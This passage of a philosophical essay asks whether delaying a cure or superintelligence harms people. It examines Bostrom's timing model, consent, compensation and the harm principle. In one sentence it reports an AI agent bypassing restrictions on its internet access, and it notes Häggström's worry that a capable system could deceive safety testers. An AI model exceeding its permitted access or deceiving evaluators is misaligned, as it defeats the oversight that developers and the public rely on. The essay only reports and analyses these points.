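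| Assumption added | Expected deaths from the delay |
|---|---|
| The cure is certain to work and reach everyone, and the ban delays it by a year | 100,000 |
| The cure has a 50 per cent chance of working | 50,000 |
| If it works, it reaches 60 per cent of patients | 30,000 |
| The ban delays it by only six months, because foreign laboratories carry on | 15,000 |
| Another treatment has already cut deaths by a fifth | 12,000 |

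None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they reduce the estimate by 88 per cent. An estimate can also be too low. If the researchers find other jobs and a one-year ban delays the cure by three years, the last figure becomes 72,000.

The figure of 12,000 is an average of two possible outcomes. The delay led to 24,000 deaths if the cure would have worked, and to none if it would have failed.

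The number of patients who miss out because of a delay depends on the share the cure would eventually reach, even if the rollout is slow. Suppose the cure would reach 20 per cent of patients in its first year, 40 per cent in its second and 60 per cent from then on. A year's delay pushes back every stage, so an extra 20 per cent of patients miss out in each of the first three years. The total is 60 per cent of one year's patients, the same as if the cure had reached 60 per cent immediately.

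The estimate, like the size of Ana's loss, is the same whoever caused the delay. It measures a loss, and calling that loss a harm requires an account of harm and a reason to hold somebody responsible. The estimate leaves out Ana and Ben, who both survive the year, and it counts the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old equally. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give the child's death more weight.

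### Bostrom's model for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how launching superintelligence would change the life expectancy of people who already exist. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, the only options are to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

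(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The simple model behind the 97 per cent figure has no option to delay launch and reduce the risk, so the figure doesn't imply that people facing a 50 per cent risk should launch today if they could spend ten years reducing it. The model also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and he allows for this in later versions of the model.

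An average can establish little about harm. In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that x could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One reader noticed that a launch would then be acceptable under the model even if it were certain to kill 97 per cent of people, provided the rest gained 1,400 years of life. The average would rise from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400), although the launch would plainly have harmed nearly everybody.

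### When to launch

The timing version of the model allows people to wait. While they wait, researchers make the technology safer, but people continue to die of other causes. If the launch happens after t years, the expected number of remaining life-years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and falls at rate r. The first part of the formula is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

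Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four fifths of them, or 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only about 8 months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, while about 1.25 per cent of people die who would have survived an immediate launch, so it is worth waiting much longer. In both cases the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

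The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

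The best wait is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high. Launching early is often better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little, and when progress is very fast the best wait is short because the risk is soon low. If people value a year of life 3 per cent less for each year they have to wait for it, the 8.1 months become 2.6 years and the 9.4 years become 11.3.

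In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. The best plan is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He also acknowledges that he treats the launch date as something one decision-maker can set, though in reality nobody controls it. A badly designed pause could move the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and the online version opens with advice not to fixate on the numbers.

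In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's model mostly counts people's well-being and ignores much of what they want, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents. This doesn't answer Haggstrom's objection, because he cares about people who don't exist yet.

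### How much safety a year must buy

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. At Bostrom's 2.5 per cent, 200 million would die each year. His constant rate matches people's average remaining lifespan but overstates deaths in the early years, because most people alive today are decades from death.

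The assumed death rate affects the results a great deal. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, putting Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75 per cent into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because a constant rate of 0.75 per cent would give the average person another 133 years even without superintelligence. A realistic rate would start near 0.75 per cent and rise as people aged, so the best wait is probably between 8 months and 11 years.

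Carlsmith also allows for a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers completely, he estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold is near 0.1 for somebody who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and near 1 for somebody who counts only the deaths of people now alive. He thinks a delay could easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. But he criticises campaigners who would halt AI over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast the risk is falling.

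Barnett, who wants to speed AI up, reasons similarly. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which we can compare with the number of deaths each delay is expected to prevent.

| Delay | Deaths from all causes during the delay | Expected deaths prevented among 8 billion people |
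|---|---|---|
| One year, cutting the risk by 10 points | 62 million | 800 million |
| Ten years, cutting the risk by 1 point | 620 million | 80 million |

Both of Barnett's judgements fit these numbers. But he also says that a decade's delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved, and that figure is too high. Even 620 million includes deaths from every cause, and AI would have to prevent all of them from the first day to save that many.

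On this count, a year's delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.8 points, which is close to the top of Carlsmith's range. He and Barnett disagree because they expect a delay to reduce the risk by different amounts. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would hardly reduce the risk, since aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through widespread use. But those examples are a poor guide to a failure that might kill everyone, because people survived the accidents and could fix what had gone wrong.

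People can also acknowledge the losses from delay and still favour it. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence takes seriously the objection that about 150,000 people die every day and that advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths. Its author still thinks the world should ideally develop powerful AI much more slowly.

### Medicine without superintelligence

All these estimates depend on how many people would die if superintelligence came later, and other medical advances could lower that number. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most people alive today could expect to still be alive then.

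One reader fairly complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such an advance is. Bostrom tries many rates of safety progress, but he gives ordinary medicine only a short discussion and some separate tables, and his main results assume that death rates stay constant. He gives reasons to expect little medical progress soon, including the time that clinical trials take, but he also says that a breakthrough could make the best launch date considerably later. Since that could change his answer so much, he should have estimated its probability, at least roughly.

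A pause might also exempt narrower AI systems useful in medicine. In the discussion below his essay, Barnett doubts these would be enough. He argues that more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as helium liquefaction. For similar reasons, he thinks curing cancer or reversing ageing will take AI that can do many kinds of work, not only medical research.

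He may be right about how medicine advances. But if new cures must wait for factories and hospitals, and people can keep building these during a pause, a year's pause would delay the cures by less than a year. The second factor in the loss calculation is therefore the delay to the treatment, not the length of the pause.

### Who loses most

If a cure arrives a year late, the people who lose their lives to the delay are those who die that year for lack of it. Anyone who dies before the original date would have missed the cure anyway, and anyone who survives until the later date still gets it. The heaviest losses therefore fall on people who are already old or seriously ill.

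They also have the most reason to accept a risky technology. If superintelligence would give everybody exactly 20 extra years, Bostrom's simple inequality would give each person a different limit on acceptable risk, depending on how many years they have left without it.

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left with it | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 80% |
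| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 60 | 80 | 25% |

A dying patient might reasonably want an AI launch that his granddaughter should oppose. At 2019 American death rates, a 25-year-old man has about a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before he is 45. He would probably survive a 20-year wait for safer AI, but a man of 85 almost certainly would not. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, its best launch date is usually earlier.

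One objection is that the old have already had their share of life. Bostrom considers the view that living much beyond 70 adds little, which would favour the young and justify longer waits. He suspects that people find this plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also notes that many old people value their time highly even under present conditions. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

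### Victims nobody can name

Ana is unusual among the victims of a delay because we know who she is. When a real government bans a technology, experts may be able to estimate how many people will die as a result, but nobody can say which people. In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling described how differently people treat such statistical victims and identifiable ones. Strangers send money when a little girl needs an expensive operation, but few people react when they hear that hospitals will get worse without a new tax and that slightly more patients will die.

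It may be impossible to identify the victims of a delay, even afterwards. Suppose Savulescu's disease kills 100,000 people during a year's delay, and the cure would have saved 60 per cent of them. Hospitals could list all the dead, but they couldn't tell which 60,000 would have lived. Those deaths shouldn't count for less because of this, since each victim lost as much as she would have if she could be identified.

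If there is a fact about which patients the cure would have saved, then on the counterfactual account the ban harmed 60,000 people, though nobody can identify them. But if chance would have decided who got the cure in time, it may be true of each patient only that she *might* have lived. By Carlson's reasoning about the darts, the ban then harmed none of them. It would be very strange if a policy could result in 60,000 more deaths and harm nobody. For policies that affect large numbers of people, it makes more sense to use expected harm and say that each patient lost a 60 per cent chance of survival.

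### People not yet conceived

Suppose Dora is born five years after the ban with an inherited disease that the technology would have cured. She would probably not exist if the state had never passed the ban, so it is unclear whether her illness should be counted among the losses.

The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Which child a couple has depends on which egg and sperm meet, and major policies and inventions affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Introducing or banning a technology that transformed medicine would probably have similar effects.

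This is the non-identity problem. As long as Dora's life is worth living, the ban hasn't made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. She therefore has no complaint about the original ban on the counterfactual account. Like Cora, she has none on the historical account either, so a critic would need a noncomparative account such as Harman's to argue that the ban harmed her.

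Parfit thought such choices could still be bad. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. If the ban means that a thousand children grow up ill when a thousand other children would have grown up healthy, that is a serious loss, even though none of the sick children would have been better off without the ban.

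But a government can't keep using this argument for as long as the ban lasts. If parliament votes to renew the ban when Dora is three, her existence doesn't depend on the result. If the technology would cure her, the renewal can make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, even though the original ban couldn't.

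## What changes if withholding is a harm

Suppose everybody agrees that the ban harmed Ana. Her supporters will probably conclude that the state needed a stronger reason than it would have needed to refuse a grant, that it should have had her consent, that the law may use force against people who withhold cures, and that somebody owes her compensation. None of these conclusions follows from the word "harm" alone. Each needs further premises, which depend partly on the account of harm.

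### A stronger reason against the ban

Most people think harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them by the same amount. This asymmetry is the main reason people argue about whether a ban is a harm.

The counterfactual account doesn't fit this asymmetry well, because it counts missed benefits as harms. If every harm needs a strong justification, so does the foundation's choice to build an opera house instead of paying for the technology. If that is too demanding, then some harms don't need a strong justification, and we can't show that the ban needs one just by calling it a harm. Feit has argued that some harms have no moral significance.

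Shiffrin argues from the asymmetry against comparative accounts. *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on her 1999 paper, illustrates the difficulty with two people. One ends up with a well-being of 421 when she would have had 422, and the other ends up at 0 when he would have been at −5. On the counterfactual account, she has been harmed and he has benefited, but it is hard to believe that we should care more about her one point than about his five.

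A defender of comparative accounts could reply that points lost below some reference point count for more than points gained above it. Suppose they count double. If Ben's reference point is 95, his level with the technology, going without it counts as a loss of 30 points. If it is 80, his level without the technology, he only misses a gain of 15. So the extra weight depends on the reference point, which is itself a baseline. Psychologists have found that people do weigh losses more heavily than gains, but a government can't work out from this where to put the reference point.

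On Shiffrin's own view, the extra weight comes from how bad the person's condition is. There is a strong reason to relieve Ana's illness and a weaker one to improve Ben's good health. However, the strong reason applies to anyone who could help Ana, including an official deciding whether to fund the research. The ban differs from a refused grant because the state blocked aid. A critic can therefore argue, without calling the ban a harm, that it needs a strong justification because Ana was badly off and the state stopped people who were about to help her.

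### Consent and the falling gold

Shiffrin's 1999 paper is best known for a story about a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. He can't ask them first, and the only way to deliver the money is to drop gold bricks from the air. One brick hits a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky keeps the brick, which he would not have received if it had missed him. He may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he can still demand damages for his arm.

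A woman whose rescuer breaks her arm while pulling her out of the water has no such claim. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the broken arm isn't really a harm to her, because the rescue outweighs it. But if that were the whole explanation, the gold would outweigh Unlucky's broken arm too.

Shiffrin thinks the cases differ because the rescuer spares the woman a greater harm, while Wealthy gives Unlucky a pure benefit, meaning a good that doesn't consist in preventing or relieving a harm. She thinks you may generally inflict a lesser harm on someone without his consent to spare him a greater one, but not to give him a pure benefit. For example, you may burn a man's arm to keep fire from his face, but it is much less clear that you may burn it to make his face extremely attractive.

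Suppose the technology in the delayed-cure case requires a painful injection, and Ana and Ben are both unconscious. Curing Ana removes a harm, so on Shiffrin's view a doctor who can't wake her may inject her. Raising Ben from 80 to 95 is a pure benefit, so the doctor should wait and ask Ben when he wakes. The rule covers only harming someone for their own sake, so it doesn't allow the doctor to hurt Ben to cure Ana.

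The rule does little to help the state defend the ban. The state could claim that protecting Ana from side effects spares her a greater harm, but she is awake and can decide for herself whether to take the risk. If the state is protecting other people, it is not acting for Ana's sake and needs a different justification.

The gold case may seem wrong partly for reasons unrelated to benefits. A falling brick could have killed Unlucky, and taking that risk with a stranger's life would be wrong even if every brick missed. If the bricks could do no worse than break an arm, Unlucky's complaint might seem weaker. Money and broken bones are also hard to compare, so there may be no fact about whether he is better off overall. Ben's injection avoids both problems if it is safe and the pain and improvement both concern his health. Giving it to him in his sleep still seems wrong, which suggests that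 Shiffrin's view holds beyond the gold case.

Another explanation is that a drowning woman would almost certainly agree to a broken arm, while Unlucky might not agree to one for gold. Shiffrin replies that the two cases would still differ if both people were equally likely to agree. She adds that consent to harm for a benefit may be harder to predict, because the value of benefits depends more on personal taste. Not everyone will share the intuition behind her first reply, but anyone who doubts it can still reach her conclusion about Ben, since nobody knows how much he would put up with for an extra 15 points.

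Shiffrin also accepts that her rule makes nearly all parents liable to their children for imposing pain, illness and eventual death on them without their consent. Parents give only pure benefits in return, because on her view being born doesn't rescue anyone, since nobody exists beforehand to be saved from anything. She thinks this liability helps to explain why the law makes parents pay child support. One could reasonably be more confident that ordinary parents have done nothing to be liable for than that Unlucky deserves damages.

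It is also hard to separate removing a harm from giving a pure benefit when one treatment does both. The technology would leave Ana at 70 instead of 20. If a bad condition is anything below 40, the first 20 of those 50 points remove a harm and the other 30 are a pure benefit. If 70 is what her life is like without the disease, it is more natural to say that all 50 points remove a harm.

Even if the ban harmed Ana, it doesn't follow that the state needed her consent. Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* that a person who wins a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and nobody thinks he should have asked the losers' permission to take it. Conversely, a doctor who gives Ben a painless and useless injection in his sleep does him no harm but still needed his consent, because it is Ben's body. The state didn't touch Ana's body or take her property, so a critic who says it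 needed her consent has to show that the laboratory's help was in some sense already hers.

### When the law may use force

If withholding a cure harms people, the law might be entitled to stop others from withholding it. Under the harm principle, which is usually applied to such cases, the state may coerce someone only to prevent harm to others. *The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the best-known positive answer to whether law has principled limits.

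John Stuart Mill, who proposed the principle in *On Liberty* (1859), applied it to failures to act as well as to actions. In a passage that appears in *Mill's Harm Principle*, he writes that people can do evil to others either way and are accountable for the injury. He thought the law could rightly compel people to give evidence in court, share in the common defence and, in some cases, save a life. But he thought that compelling people to prevent evil requires much more caution than stopping them from doing it, and should be the exception.

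Feinberg defended one such exception in *Harm to Others* (1984). According to *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005), he concluded that the criminal law may hold a bystander liable for failing to rescue a stranger in serious danger whom the bystander could easily save. Critics call such statutes Bad Samaritan laws. In *Against Samaritan Laws* (2018), Melkevik argues against them and defends the common law's refusal to impose a duty to rescue.

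Feinberg's conclusion wouldn't justify forcing the only capable scientist to build Ana's technology. Ana is in serious danger, but a year of skilled work is not an easy rescue. His conclusion would come closer to applying to a company that already has a finished cure and could release it at almost no cost.

A wide account of harm removes these limits. The philosopher Holtug (2002) shows how in *El Principio de Daño*, a Spanish translation of his article *The Harm Principle*, by combining the harm principle with the counterfactual account. Suppose you could pay for a stranger to go on a Caribbean cruise. If you don't, she will be worse off than if you had, so on the counterfactual account you harm her. Taxing you to pay for her cruise would prevent that harm, so the harm principle doesn't rule out the tax.

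For the same reason, the principle wouldn't stop the state from forcing the scientist to work so that Ben could have his extra 15 points. It wouldn't stop the state from banning her work either. Holtug mentions people who are upset merely because others use in vitro fertilisation. If the new technology upset some people as much, they would be a little worse off with it, and a ban would prevent that harm.

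A defender of the harm principle could reply that it states only a necessary condition for coercion. The state might have other reasons not to tax people for strangers' holidays, such as the cost. Holtug accepts the point about necessity and agrees that a liberal can add further principles. But those principles would then be protecting the scientist's freedom, and the harm principle would contribute almost nothing.

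Another reply is to ignore small harms. Holtug objects that small harms to many people can add up. If the state may stop someone from causing one person some amount of pain, it should also be allowed to stop him from causing slightly less pain to each of a hundred people. If we repeat this step often enough, mild distress spread over very many people could justify banning a book or a medical technology.

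If the state could use force only against people who do harm, and not against those who merely allow it, it couldn't coerce the person who won't pay for the cruise or the scientist. Holtug points out that it also couldn't coerce a doctor who refuses antibiotics to a dying patient for no reason, or parents who refuse to feed their child. Most liberals think the state may coerce the doctor and the parents.

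Holtug also considers a definition that resembles the idea of blocking aid. On this view, you harm someone only if you reduce the well-being she would have received from a source other than you. If a mother posts her daughter a ticket for the cruise, you harm the daughter by intercepting and destroying it, but you wouldn't harm her by merely refusing to buy her a ticket. The table compares this definition with the counterfactual account and with the results that Holtug thinks a supporter of the harm principle would want.

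| Does this harm the person who goes without? | Counterfactual account | Only losses from another source | Result a supporter would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| You refuse to pay for a stranger's cruise | Yes | No | No |
| You destroy a ticket her mother sent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You persuade her mother to give the money to Oxfam instead | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctor refuses a dying patient antibiotics for no reason | Yes | No | Yes |

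The Oxfam case is a smaller problem than it looks, because the mother, like a funder who takes a referee's honest advice, is no longer willing to help. A definition that covered only blocked aid would count destroying the ticket as a harm, but not persuading her. The doctor is a harder case, because he blocks nobody else's help. He is liable because he has a duty to his patient.

Feinberg's more general solution was to count only setbacks to a person's interests. By interests he meant roughly her basic aims, such as raising a family or writing novels, and the things she needs to pursue them, such as health. This distinguishes medicine from cruises, and would probably distinguish Ana from Ben. Holtug objects that if a bored housewife uses a slingshot to fire stones at the legs of passers-by, the state may obviously stop her, even though the pain is sharp but brief and doesn't interfere with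 anyone's basic aims. He adds that a blasphemous book might set back the basic aims of a believer whose life centres on spreading his religion.

A final option is to count only harms that wrong somebody. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this approach and thought one can harm a person by denying him what he is due. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes his view that harm gets "its specific meaning from the moral theory within which it is embedded". If the patient is due treatment, the doctor harms him by withholding it. But we then need a theory of what people are due before we can apply the harm principle. The dispute about the scientist becomes one about whether she owes Ana her work, and calling her refusal a harm doesn't help settle it.

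Holtug concludes that we should reject the harm principle, because no account of harm makes it plausible. He accepts that an account of harm may be correct even if it makes the principle useless. One could equally conclude that the cruise example is a problem for the counterfactual account rather than for Mill's principle. Either way, someone who calls every missed benefit a harm can't also rely on the harm principle to protect people's freedom.

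The state may be able to justify coercing the scientist without showing that she harms Ana. Holtug distinguishes two versions of the principle. On the first, the state may coerce only the person who causes the harm. On the second, it may coerce anyone if doing so prevents harm, so it could make people give blood to haemophiliacs even though the donors did nothing to cause the disease. Ana's illness would then be enough to satisfy the second version, whether or not the scientist's refusal counts as a harm. The first version would allow the state to coerce the scientist only if the refusal counts as a harm, because otherwise the harm comes only from the disease.

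### A claim to compensation

MIT OpenCourseWare's notes begin with the common but overly simple idea that a person should be entitled to seek compensation if and only if she has suffered a harm. Rabenberg thinks a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed whether the loss is an accident or a theft, but is wronged only if it is a theft. If that is right, a court can use the size of the loss to decide how much to award, but not whether anyone has to pay.

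Ana therefore needs both a loss and a reason why the state should compensate her for it. The reason could be that the state wrongly blocked aid. If the ban harmed her at all, Perry would let her claim for all 50 points.

The state might owe Ana something even if the ban was justified. In an example of Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. By the same reasoning, a state that rightly bans a technology because it endangers others might owe something to the patients who go without it. People like Ana bear most of the burden of a ban meant for everyone's safety, and it seems fair for those it protects to share that burden.

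The comparison is imperfect because the furniture belonged to the cabin's owner, while the technology never belonged to Ana. But fairness can be a reason to help her even if she has no right to the technology. The state could pay for her care during the delay, and it would have less reason to pay Ben, who is well off without the technology. Both conclusions hold whether or not the ban harmed them.

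### Whether to drop the concept

Since calling something a harm settles so little, perhaps we should stop using the word. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley argued that moral philosophers should do without the concept. As Rabenberg explains, Bradley proposed seven requirements for an account of harm and concluded that the existing accounts all fail. An account should fit the clear cases, apply to beings other than healthy adults, explain what all harms have in common, and not presuppose that harming is wrong or that any particular theory of well-being is true. It should also explain why harm matters to a person planning her own life, and why there might be moral rules against causing it.

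Rabenberg is wary of the last two requirements. A good account of harm should meet them if they mean only that there is some reason not to harm people. But if they mean that every harm must be serious enough to justify a strict rule against it, minor harms won't count as harms.

Alastair Norcross would give the word "harm" less weight. Like Northcott, he compares an act with particular alternatives, and he thinks the context of a conversation determines which alternative people have in mind when they speak of harm. If a parliament is choosing between banning the technology and permitting it, "the ban harms Ana" is true. If it has ruled out permission and is choosing between a one-year ban and a ten-year ban, someone could truthfully say that the one-year ban benefits her. *Some Acts Really Harm* notes that Norcross doesn't discourage people from using the word, as long as they understand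 it this way.

Carlson explains why this doesn't trouble Norcross. Norcross is a consequentialist, so he judges acts by their outcomes and can compare 20 with 70 directly. Ana's well-being still matters, but calling the act a harm adds nothing to the comparison. Someone who isn't a consequentialist can often use the same method. "The state blocked aid that would have left Ana at 70, and she is now at 20" is more informative than "the state harmed Ana".

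The main reply is that rules about consent and compensation still need a notion of harm. A doctor with an unconscious patient has to know whether operating would spare her something bad or give her something extra. His permission to operate shouldn't change because a colleague walks in and mentions another treatment, so it can't depend on the conversational context. To set Ana's compensation, a court has to choose whether to compare her situation with permission or with a longer ban, and defend that choice. Norcross could answer that legal rules provide a fixed context, but someone still has to decide what those rules should be.

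Other philosophers think Bradley gave up too soon. Unruh takes her requirements for an account of harm from his and argues that her hybrid account classifies every harm correctly. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg propose a new definition, based on an event's negative influence on well-being, which they think avoids the faults of its main rivals. Fiona Woollard, who defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm, thinks recognising clear cases is enough for her purposes. We use concepts such as knowledge and art without agreed definitions, and we can see that a broken arm is a harm without defining harm.

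Clear cases of harm are enough for most of medical ethics and criminal law. They are less useful for withheld technology, because Ben isn't a clear case, and people who agree that Ana's pain is a harm still disagree about whether the ban harmed her. Avoiding the word "harm" wouldn't end that disagreement, because a court that awarded Ana damages for "loss" would still have to decide whether she had lost 30 points or 50.

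## Stopping AI and building AI: which account the symmetry claim needs

People who object that stopping AI imposes on others without their consent are replying to the same objection about building it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and they refuse. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new AI system might endanger.

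A patient can refuse consent to an operation without stopping anyone else's. Häggström doubts that this kind of consent suits large engineering projects, and reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everybody affected by a project has a veto, one refusal is enough to stop it, so hardly any large project would go ahead. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then inappropriate to speak of informed consent.

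Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, meaning a democratic mandate from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He says nothing like this exists today. He thinks the companies need this mandate even if their plans succeed, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

Another problem with the veto matters more for the symmetry claim. Defenders of the veto assume that if somebody refuses, nobody builds anything. But Ana could refuse just as firmly to let anyone stop the work. If building and stopping are the only options and each needs everyone's permission, Ben can forbid building and Ana can forbid stopping, so neither is permitted. A defender of individual consent therefore has to explain why only one option needs permission. A natural explanation is that building AI could harm people while stopping it could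 only fail to help them, but this explanation fails if the symmetry claim is true.

### The claim and the people who come close to making it

In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed.

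We can set out the symmetry claim as an argument against people who would stop AI on grounds of consent:

1. Building advanced AI exposes people to serious harm without their consent.
2. This is a strong moral objection to building it.
3. Stopping AI leaves some people ill or dead whom it would have cured, also without their consent.
4. Leaving them without the cure harms them in the same morally relevant way as an AI catastrophe would harm its victims.
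5. So there is an equally strong moral objection to stopping AI.

Häggström's argument supplies the first two premises. The third is a forecast about medicine, and the fourth needs an account of harm.

Bostrom supports the third premise when he denies that the choice is between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". People face disease, ageing and other dangers without superintelligence, so he sees a choice between two risky paths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. But AI causes the deaths only in the book's title. Bostrom's claim that the path without AI is dangerous doesn't imply that whoever keeps people on it has harmed them.

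Barnett comes closer to the fourth premise. In 2025 he asked whether it was justifiable to impose costs on people now alive, including slower medical progress, just to reduce what he considered a fairly small probability that AI would forcibly replace humanity. In his 2026 essay he wrote of policies that impose massive *harms* on these people. The change from costs to harms matters, but he doesn't give an account of harm to support it. When he writes about coercion, he defends people's freedom to innovate and doesn't argue that a pause needs the patients' consent.

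He does point out a different symmetry. Most stories about how AI could destroy humanity assume that it would be extremely capable, and he argues that an equally capable system could cure ageing. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the dangers of powerful AI seriously but dismisses its benefits. But it concerns how much AI could help or harm people, and leaves open whether going without a cure is morally like being killed.

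### Who has to justify what

Some opponents of a pause think stopping AI needs more justification than building it, so the two aren't morally symmetrical. The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thinks the burden of proof is on those who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. In her view, advocates should call for a moratorium only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks.

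One reader replied that a pause would be worthwhile if its expected benefits even slightly outweighed its expected downsides. Governments may have had bad reasons for not pausing other technologies, or few of those technologies may have been as dangerous. If you needed to shoot a tiger but your new gun seemed slightly more likely to fire in your face, you would stop developing it, however well most inventions have turned out.

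A defender of Belrose's view answered with an example about censorship, in which a national leader's adviser calculates that silencing a professor with worthless opinions would do slightly more good than harm. The defender said the leader should probably still leave the professor alone, because such calculations often miss something and the general rule against censorship is more reliable. The defender added that imposing a new rule on everyone needs a justification, and that nobody would have wanted bicycles banned pending proof that they were safe.

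This is a good reason to distrust a narrow margin, but the rule against censorship protects the professor, whose counterpart here is the AI developer. If a ban needs justification because it coerces developers, it would need the same justification if they were making chewing gum. This argument doesn't depend on Ana's illness, so it can't show that the ban harms her or that anyone should have asked her. Freedom to innovate also usually has less weight when the work endangers others, whereas a bicycle mainly endangers its rider.

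Häggström thinks developers should have to show, before they release a system, that its risk is small. He doubts that current safety tests can show this, because no finite number of tests covers every situation and a clever enough system could deceive the testers.

The two burdens are compatible. A state might have to show a serious danger before it forbids anything, and a company might have to show that it has dealt with the danger before it releases anything. The burdens conflict when nobody can estimate the risk with confidence. Each side then wins if the other has to prove its case, so we can't decide who bears the burden just by pointing out that the evidence is poor.

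### Both acts under each account

Suppose the technology that would cure Ana is a very powerful AI system. The table shows whom each act would harm.

| Account | Building AI, if it ends in catastrophe | Stopping AI, if it would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Harms everyone who would otherwise have lived on | Harms Ana and Ben |
| Historical | Harms everyone it makes worse off than before | Harms Ana only if the ban helps cause her decline, and doesn't harm Ben |
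| Noncomparative | Harms everyone it kills or injures | Harms Ana only if blocking the cure causes her illness or death, and doesn't harm Ben |

The middle column assumes that killing people makes them worse off and is bad for them in itself. Defenders of the historical and noncomparative accounts have some trouble explaining why, but an account that implied human extinction harmed nobody would be of little use.

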